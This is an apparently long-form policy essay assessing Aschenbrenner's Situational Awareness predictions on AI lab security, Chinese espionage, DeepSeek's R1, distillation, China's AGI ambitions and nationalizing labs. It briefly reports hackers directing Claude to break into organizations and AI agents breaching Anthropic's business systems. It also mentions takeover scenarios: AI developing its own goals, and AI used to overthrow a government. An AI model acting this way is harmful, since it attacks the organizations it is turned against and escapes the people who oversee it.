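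His forecast of a government project is a partial exception. He told Patel that an investor in AI would have to "get it right on nationalization", because the state might take over the companies just as they became valuable. He now owns a large stake in a company that he forecast the government would take control of, in some form, by 2027 or 2028.

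## Chinese espionage and whether secrecy can preserve a lead

A two-year American lead would be worth little if China could quickly copy the work behind it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. He thought such leaks were the most likely way for China to stay competitive. His argument holds only if Chinese spies can easily steal the secrets and Chinese researchers cannot soon discover them on their own.

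### What a spy could take

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the finished product. Aschenbrenner told Patel that stealing them would be like getting a replica of the atomic bomb. He didn't think GPT-4's weights were worth much to China. His worst fear was that China, even if far behind, would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion and then start its own.

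Aschenbrenner thought that in 2024 algorithmic secrets mattered more than model weights, and that they were worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, two years of secrets are worth a factor of 10 in computing power, and four years a factor of 100. He thought export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs about threefold, which one year of leaked secrets would offset. But the calculation assumes that China discovers none of the secrets itself.

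Engineers also know how to keep a training run going across thousands of chips. Much of this know-how is in their heads, so it is harder to steal, but Aschenbrenner expected China to work it out.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than model weights, mainly because they are much smaller. If a laboratory limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, but an employee can explain a new training method in a single conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 specialists for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organization RAND. Some of them said that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The researchers also found that a stolen method can improve every later model, but only if the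 thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

### From start-up security to sealed facilities

Aschenbrenner thought AI labs protected their work about as well as an ordinary start-up. Thousands of people knew the most important secrets, and he said a spy could learn some of them at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. He told Patel that Google DeepMind probably had the best security, yet it rated itself at level zero on its own scale of zero to four.

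As a first step, Aschenbrenner wanted AI labs to copy the secrecy of quantitative trading firms. Employees there could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, but many of these firms have kept their secrets for years. He believed a private company could reach this standard and resist ordinary economic espionage.

Aschenbrenner wanted much stronger protection for when China made AI its top intelligence priority. Data centres would be disconnected from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Staff would need security clearances, work in sealed rooms and get several people's approval before running any code. A security expert had told him that even if a private company ran a crash security programme, China could probably still steal the model weights, so he thought this level of protection needed the government.

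RAND (2024) published a more detailed scale for protecting model weights shortly before the interview. It defines each security level (SL) by the kind of attacker a laboratory should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers |
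| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network |

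Start-up security is roughly at SL1 or SL2, trading-firm security at SL3, and the sealed facilities at SL5. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national-security agencies, which supports Aschenbrenner's view. But the experts disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

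### Whether China would be "stuck"

Even perfect security can't preserve a lead if the rival can make the same discoveries independently. Aschenbrenner told Patel that if China couldn't steal the reinforcement-learning method that got American labs past the data wall, "then they're stuck."

Patel asked whether someone could write the method on the back of a napkin. If so, he saw no reason why Chinese researchers couldn't find it. Aschenbrenner replied that the basic idea might look obvious afterwards but would depend on many details. Patel then asked why China could solve the engineering problems but not this one. "I don't know," Aschenbrenner said, and told a story about the German atomic bomb project.

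A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In 1940, Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, found that graphite would probably work. Leo Szilard urged him to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper but reluctantly agreed. In January 1941, Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research, gives the usual account that Germany then dropped graphite and depended on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly cut off. Aschenbrenner argued that publishing Fermi's result would have let the Germans correct the mistake.

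Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) cast doubt on that account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements and found that Bothe's graphite really was too impure. It contained about seven parts per million of boron, a strong neutron absorber, more than any graphite Fermi considered. American manufacturers could get exceptionally pure petroleum coke, while German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment, but Bothe apparently never heard directly about his results.

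Publication might still have helped Germany by showing that purer graphite was worth looking for. But German scientists would have had to find or make it in wartime, so secrecy was probably a smaller cause of their failure than Aschenbrenner claimed. The story also depends on a rival that pursued the wrong approach, and it gives no reason to expect China to do the same.

### The Soviet copy

Patel answered with a story he had heard from Richard Rhodes. Soviet scientists told Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw their project, that they could improve on the American bomb. Beria ordered them to copy it and threatened their families. Patel concluded that the Soviets could have built a bomb of their own, and that several groups often reach the next invention at about the same time.

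The historian David Holloway's research gives him considerable support. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway described two Soviet physicists who used a paper openly published in Britain to calculate, before the German invasion, that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. Holloway thought the Soviets could have built a bomb without intelligence, but more slowly. In 1951 they tested an improved design that yielded 38 kilotons, compared with 22 for the copy they had tested in 1949.

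But the copy existed because of espionage. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) recounts that Los Alamos was a secret town, left off maps, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its secrets to Moscow. They included a sketch of the bomb and the method of detonating it by crushing its core with explosives. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway believed stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years.

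Stolen documents were also useless until the Soviet leadership acted on them. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but Beria suspected a trap and nothing happened. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. In 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for or mining uranium. China would similarly need chips to use a stolen training method.

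The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. If espionage saved the Soviets one or two years, perfect secrecy would have extended it to five or six. Patel is right that the Soviets would have built the bomb anyway, but Aschenbrenner told him that even six months would make a huge difference in AI. They can agree on the history and still disagree about whether those extra months would be decisive.

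A government also can't count on knowing how long its lead will last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how American decisions about diplomacy and demobilization after 1945 depended on guesses about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. The first Soviet test came much earlier than American officials had expected.

### DeepSeek's reasoning model

The best test of Aschenbrenner's prediction came seven months after the interview. On 20 January 2025, only four months after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published a working method for training it.

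The method was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave a language model mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and training strengthened those that did better than the group's average:

A = (r − mean) / s

Here r is the reward for one answer, the mean and standard deviation s are calculated over the whole group, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the four correct ones earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. In DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues reported that an experimental version trained this way, without worked examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 71% on a difficult school mathematics competition.

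This was an early form of the method Aschenbrenner had hoped to keep from China, so his prediction that China would be stuck without stealing it looks wrong. DeepSeek had published the formula for comparing answers within a group in February 2024, before o1 and the interview. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar approach in the same week as R1. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, had little reason to flatter a competitor, but he wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

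Secrecy may still have given OpenAI some extra time. Press reports described a reasoning project inside the company as early as November 2023, 14 months before R1. At half an order of magnitude a year, a 14-month lead is equivalent to having about 4 times the computing power, and the four months between the public releases are equivalent to about 1.5 times. Both are well below Aschenbrenner's range of 10 to 100 times.

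By selling o1, OpenAI also revealed that reasoning models worked, although it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A laboratory could have kept this idea secret longer only by delaying the product that paid for its research. Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy is stronger for methods that outsiders can't detect from the finished model.

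On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Donald Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Much of the alarm came from a reported training cost of $5.6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, and left out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who thought DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

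### Copying a model through its answers

American companies soon accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer can do this without entering a laboratory or seeing the other model's weights. Aschenbrenner left distillation out of his account of what China could take, although RAND listed it in 2024 as a way to attack a model.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it repeated the accusation to a House committee in February 2026. That month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the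 reasoning behind an answer or to grade other answers.

DeepSeek responded to the accusation about R1 when Nature published a revised version of its paper in September 2025. It said that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but that its base model's training data included web pages containing text from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't rule out distillation, but he thought other laboratories' replication attempts showed that the method worked without it. Critics also accused the American companies of hypocrisy because they had trained on other people's writing without permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

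Anthropic's figures cover later activity, so they don't show how DeepSeek trained R1. Anthropic also compiled them itself, and it benefits from tighter restrictions on its Chinese competitors. If the figures are right, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might improve a particular skill, but they are far fewer than the roughly 800,000 examples used in just one late stage of R1's training. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have a much broader effect.

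Distillation probably helps a follower stay close more than it helps a follower take the lead, because someone else must first build and sell the better model. Isolated data centres and cleared staff do little to stop distillation, so companies have to check who their customers are and spot suspicious patterns in their requests.

### Documented theft and intrusion

The clearest case of theft involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged in March 2024. He copied confidential files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which got past Google's monitoring. *Situational Awareness* cites this as an example of how easily an employee could steal from even the best-protected company. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade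 secrets.

Ding took documents about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The documents were closer to engineering know-how, which Aschenbrenner expected China to develop anyway, than to a new training method or model weights. The espionage convictions mean the jury believed Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, but they do not show that the government sent him.

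Chinese state hackers have also used American AI as a tool. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it confidently linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, though it sometimes invented login details. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for others to check its claims. The hackers misused a service that Anthropic sells, and the report did not accuse them of stealing the model.

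Two incidents in October 2026 exposed weaknesses at the laboratories, but no public evidence links either to China. On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that month in *OpenAI employee arrested* that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

In the other incident, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the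 risk.

None of these cases, nor the 2023 breach at OpenAI, shows China stealing the weights or central training methods of a leading American model. This is only weak evidence that China hasn't stolen them, because the most capable intelligence agencies are good at staying hidden. National-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. *Situational Awareness* quotes a passage in which Andreessen went further and assumed, without offering evidence, that China was downloading all the laboratories' research every night.

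### What the laboratories have promised

The laboratories have tightened security since the interview, but their published commitments fall well short of SL5. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It did not promise to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection for models that can speed up AI research, but as a standard for the whole industry, because one company's security achieves less if its competitors' security is weak.

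*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first issued in 2026, is an attempt to turn the highest security level into requirements for data centres. The rules for protecting secrets would be a greater burden on researchers. At the top level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, researchers could not do secret work from home, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several.

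Such rules would slow the research that produces the lead. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that state-proof security would greatly slow work on both safety and capabilities. Aschenbrenner answered this kind of objection by saying that America would do better to keep 90% of its speed than to let China steal everything. He is clearly right if China could not make progress without stealing.

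The choice is closer if China can soon find the same methods. At half an OOM of progress a year, a 10% slowdown loses 0.05 OOM annually. If secrecy delays China by an extra four months, it adds about 0.17 OOM to the lead, which the slowdown would use up in a little over three years. The strictest rules might slow progress by much more than 10%. This favours the less disruptive measures at the lower levels, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most leading developers might already be adopting, and strict protection for weights, which a rival cannot reproduce just by having the same idea.

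### Suspicion and the supply of researchers

Strict vetting could also drive away the people whose work it is meant to protect. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, compared with 37% in the United States. If many of those educated in China left, China could gain their knowledge without espionage.

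The United States has lost a Chinese scientist over security fears before. It detained the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on suspicion of communism and let him go to China in 1955, where he led the development of the country's missiles. In 2022, the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, after complaints of bias. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers.

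Aschenbrenner's proposals did not single out Chinese employees, and fear of espionage isn't in itself prejudice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that specialists considered human sources, including employees who talk too freely, the most serious threat to algorithmic secrets. But nationality is a poor guide to who will leak. Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviets. Fuchs was a German refugee, but Hall and Greenglass were born in New York.

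Laboratories can reduce both risks by limiting what each employee can see, whatever their background. This becomes harder at the highest level of security, where staff would need government clearances or an equivalent. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, so many of the foreign researchers now at American laboratories could not do the most sensitive work.

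## Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Strict security might be worth the loss of some researchers if China were making an all-out attempt to build superintelligence, but Aschenbrenner didn't know whether it was. The only direct evidence he offered Patel was a second-hand story about a Chinese AI researcher who had supposedly said at a conference that he was the most senior person the authorities would let travel to such events. Aschenbrenner called this "a kind of classic Eastern Bloc move", but said he didn't know if the story was true.

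Aschenbrenner said China had a lot of unused industrial capacity, could already make 7-nanometre chips, and had added as much electric power in ten years as the whole American grid. "Maybe that isn't activated for AI yet," he told Patel, but he expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI at some point and then try to outbuild the United States.

Evidence that China wasn't racing in 2024 therefore doesn't refute Aschenbrenner. But he didn't say when Beijing would wake up to AGI, so his claim is hard to test. The fairest check is what Beijing has done as models have improved.

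### The case that Americans invented the race

In November 2024 Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete that the congressional commission had called for a race to AGI on "threadbare evidence". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race talk in 2018, went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the idea of the US and China racing to dominate the world through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argued that almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the story is in the West, and that many of them gain from it through investments or lighter regulation. In his view, the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

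The point about motives is weaker, since a company can profit from a true warning. China's actions matter more. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that the top leaders had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan-style project.

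Official policy is mostly about putting AI to use. China aims to integrate AI across 90% of its economy by 2030, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, 2026) points out that the government's main blueprint for this, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread over decades and gave nobody a sudden victory. An ageing population and weak demand at home give Beijing practical reasons to want AI in factories and offices soon.

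The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for him, but it also quotes China specialists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer chips and less money. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly described Chinese developers as competing in other ways, including on efficiency and adoption.

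### Four questions in one

"Is China racing?" combines at least four questions, and the answers differ.

| Question | Answer by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do Chinese companies compete with American ones? | Yes |
| Do they want to build AGI? | Several leading ones say so |
| Is the state running a crash programme? | No public sign of one |
| Does it seek decisive military advantage from superintelligence? | Not shown |

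The companies are clearly competing. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 189 models, according to a September essay by the Chinese writer Zhou Li. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all let anyone download their best models' weights and charge a fraction of American prices. VandeHei found that Chinese firms made five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models.

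Many of these companies also say they want AGI. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent (described in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The blogger's impression was that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but mostly not in superintelligence.

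Sceptics reply that the spending falls short of the rhetoric. Transformer compared the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. Alibaba is a fairer comparison because Zhipu is small. In February 2025, Alibaba committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, under 3% of what Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the largest American companies to spend together in 2026.

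Chinese researchers also disagree about how to get to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think it will require systems that act in the physical world. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes developers in Wuhan who hope to reach AGI by feeding AI data from the whole range of human activity. For them, spreading AI through a city is a way to reach AGI, so a government focused on adoption could also be pursuing AGI.

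### What the state is doing

The best evidence that Beijing's aims have changed is its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026. It mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and promises to "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either "AGI" or merely "general-purpose AI". Western readers used to assume the second meaning. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argued that this reading is now hard to defend, because the plan lists the term separately from general-purpose large models. Transformer read "explore development paths" as cautious and uncommitted. Both can be right, since a government can take AGI seriously as a research goal without rushing to build it.

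The state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for the AI industry in early 2025, but support for a whole industry is not a crash programme. At about the same time, according to Reuters, China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. This advice gives Aschenbrenner's anecdote some support, but a government might also give it to protect commercial secrets or because it feared that the Americans would detain an executive.

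A crash programme would need a very large number of chips in one place, but the state has made no concerted move to centralize computing power. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for China, according to the Financial Times. That order would not make sense if the government expected superintelligence to be decisive within three years, though it would if the goal were a domestic chip industry in ten years.

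A secret project is still possible, but chips are scarce in China, so a large project would probably have to take them from Alibaba, Moonshot and their competitors. Yet those companies' models have been getting closer to the American ones.

### What Beijing wants from AI

The military question is the hardest to answer from public sources. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded in 2024 that China was developing new technologies partly to prepare for a possible conflict with the United States over Taiwan. VandeHei wrote that both governments believe the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades "economically and militarily". *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) described Xi's attendance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 as a sign that AI had become a pillar of China's geopolitical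 strategy.

All this shows that China wants power through AI, but not that it plans to disarm the United States with superintelligence, which is the danger in Aschenbrenner's scenario. Xi used his speech to promote open-source technology and a larger Chinese role in writing the rules for AI, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). A state that expected its models to become decisive weapons would have a strong reason to stop its companies from giving the weights away. Restrictions on releasing the best Chinese models would be an early sign that Beijing's view had changed.

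The Party's most visible fear is for its own control. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned publicly that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China". Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argued that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. A party that worries about what chatbots tell its citizens has good reason to distrust a superintelligence, but also good reason not to let the Americans be the only ones who have one.

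Chinese discussion of the larger danger has become more open. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with the phrase "better slow than sorry" in the headline. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published a warning that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reported that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, the idea at the centre of Aschenbrenner's argument has now appeared in a journal that Party officials read.

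### How far behind China is

Most experts think Chinese models trail the best American ones by about half a year, according to VandeHei. He adds that nobody has a reliable way to measure the gap and that each new release changes the estimate. The estimate also compares only models that companies have released.

METR's figures give an idea of how large a six-month lead is. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, six months is about 1.7 doublings, or a factor of 3.2. When the best American models can manage tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, a model six months behind on the same curve would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours. At the normal pace of research, that lead is a commercial advantage. If AI research sped up tenfold, six months would bring as much progress as five years at the normal pace.

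The present lead is a quarter of the roughly two years that Aschenbrenner thought safe. The narrow lead matters whether or not Beijing is racing, because Chinese companies got this close without a crash programme. The Lowy Institute argued in January 2026 that if American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, and that America would be no more able to keep its monopoly than it was with the atomic bomb.

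Chips are China's main weakness. Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an Nvidia H100, a full year's output would have filled only a fifth of the 1 GW cluster that Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026. Huawei has presumably increased production since, but VandeHei still described it as far behind Nvidia in September 2026. Chinese engineers are trying to get more out of the chips they have. In *Import AI 482*, Clark described a new benchmark from Shenzhen that makes it easier to use AI to write faster low-level code for Huawei's chips.

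The United States has also eased China's chip shortage. In 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia persuaded Trump to drop a ban on chip sales to China, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American designs (Phenomenal World, 2025). Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep". Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the United States had repeatedly loosened its export controls.

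China has a large advantage in electricity. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimates that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. Some of that capacity will be wind and solar, which generate power only part of the time, and most of it will go to uses other than AI. China also can't use much spare electricity for AI until it has enough good chips. Zhou wrote that people in the industry now see power, rather than chips, as the hard limit on AI computing, which may be true in America but not in China.

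Aschenbrenner was right that China could build the power stations for a 100 GW cluster more easily than America could. But China can't currently get enough chips to fill one, and whether that changes depends on Huawei's chip production and US export policy.

### Whether American talk could create the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh is more worried that the fiction could come true. If Chinese leaders hear for years that America is racing them to a decisive weapon, they may decide they have to race too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that believing the winner takes everything makes a conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan.

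The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it operated. Showing this would require evidence that Chinese policy changed after the American talk, along with documents or testimony in which officials gave that talk as a reason. It would also require ruling out the other obvious causes, such as ChatGPT's success, the progress of China's own companies and the chip controls.

The timing is ambiguous at best. The Five-Year Plan's line on AGI came almost two years after *Situational Awareness*, but also a year after DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese company could compete. Some of the ideas are older than the essays. In 2023 Zhu proposed to China's top political advisory body that the country treat AI with the urgency of a nuclear weapons programme. By Transformer's own account, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017 as a reaction to a Chinese plan to lead the world in AI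 by 2030.

There is better evidence that American actions have hardened Chinese policy. The Commission found that China's drive for self-sufficiency was partly a response to a world its leaders saw as increasingly hostile. Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China’s hard-tech rise core to his policy*, argued that American containment was fuelling Xi's technology plans. But both were writing about industrial policy in general, and a country cut off from foreign chips would try to make its own whether or not Americans talked about superintelligence.

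Race talk has probably done more harm to Chinese people who favour caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said there that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it is first-hand and fits with how Beijing has received American warnings. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, wrote that Chinese officials had dismissed some of these warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Americans make that suspicion easy to believe when they say they must beat China and also ask it to be careful.

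Aschenbrenner's own effect on China is even harder to trace. No Chinese official is known to have replied to the essays or the interview. In late 2026, Chinese outlets such as Ifeng and Tencent wrote mostly about his fund and called him the "AI stock god" in headlines. The closest thing to an official response to American talk of superintelligence came in September 2026, when the foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

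The rhetoric also has not stopped the two governments from talking. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting added little detail, so it is too early to say what the guardrails will be.

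## Government project or private companies

Any AI guardrails that Trump and Xi agree on will have to bind American laboratories, and private companies own all the leading ones. In the interview, Aschenbrenner and Patel argued longest about whether the government should take charge of these laboratories.

### Aschenbrenner's case for the state

Aschenbrenner's starting point was that only two or three companies could afford the largest clusters, and that a single company might get six months ahead of the rest. He didn't expect open-source developers to catch up, because they relied on published methods and the leading labs had stopped publishing theirs. He thought open models would help spread the benefits but would trail by about two years, too far behind to restrain the leader.

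Aschenbrenner worried that if a private company built AGI, its chief executive might control the most powerful weapon in history. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that an executive who wanted to overthrow the government wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, since AI would be doing most of their work. He also worried about rogue employees, because the labs didn't vet their staff and had few internal controls.

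Patel compared the executive to the owner of a fertilizer factory, who could have blown up ancient Rome and could probably blow up Washington, yet lives peacefully among other people who control vital resources. Aschenbrenner replied that a fertilizer manufacturer can't overthrow the US government. He also expected progress to be so fast that other people would have little time to develop defences. He thought that countries keep nuclear weapons in check through laws and courts, and that nobody would be safer if many companies had their own.

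Aschenbrenner thought the need to protect against Chinese espionage was enough reason on its own for a government project. He also doubted that ordinary regulation could cope with an intelligence explosion. Someone might have to decide quickly, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months while China was using stolen weights to catch up. He compared handling such decisions to fighting a war, though he wasn't confident that a government project would handle them competently.

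Aschenbrenner trusted the state because of its institutions. Congress would have to vote the money, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He didn't want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which the government hid even from the vice president. Courts and the First Amendment would still apply, and developers would train AI systems to follow the Constitution, just as generals must refuse unlawful orders.

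Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether he would still want a government project if China did not exist and the only rivals were countries such as Iran and North Korea, which were not close behind. Aschenbrenner said the technology would still need protection, because Russia, Iran and North Korea would try to get it. But he agreed that there would have been more room for private development if AGI had arrived in 2005, when the United States had no serious rival. His case for a government project is therefore weaker if the foreign threat is smaller than he believed.

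### Patel's case for waiting

Patel thought a government with superintelligence could be as dangerous as a company with it, because the state already has a monopoly on legal force and whoever won the next election would command the project. He also doubted that two centuries of American history showed the country's institutions would hold. They had nearly broken several times, and he called dictatorship the default state of mankind. He compared Aschenbrenner's argument to the claim that nuclear war must be unlikely because 80 years have passed without one.

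Aschenbrenner answered that American institutions had at least survived their tests, while OpenAI's board had failed its first. That difference is real, but the comparison suffers from selection bias, because people can make this argument only in countries whose institutions have survived so far.

Patel also questioned whether a merged project would be faster. Each company has its own software and way of training models, and someone would have to choose between them before committing a huge cluster to one run. Aschenbrenner said Google's merger of its two AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, had been somewhat messy but had turned out well. Patel pointed out that the two laboratories already belonged to the same company and had merged much earlier in the technology's development.

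Patel wanted the government to hold off on nationalizing the labs until it was clearer how fast AI would improve, because the government could still take them over later but might never give them up if it moved too early. But Aschenbrenner thought the government would need a couple of years to secure the labs and build a working organization, so if superintelligence follows AGI within one year, the evidence Patel wanted could come too late.

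Governments can reduce this problem by first taking steps they can reverse, such as better security and closer monitoring. Aschenbrenner and Patel nearly agreed on this when discussing responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stronger safeguards once its models reach certain abilities. Advocates had presented these policies to Patel, who leans libertarian, as a way to avoid nationalization. Aschenbrenner valued them as warning lights and said an automated AI researcher would mean "crunch time".

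METR found a much smaller speed-up at Anthropic than the one in Aschenbrenner's scenario, so some of the evidence Patel asked for now exists, but it hasn't settled the question.

### Where they agreed

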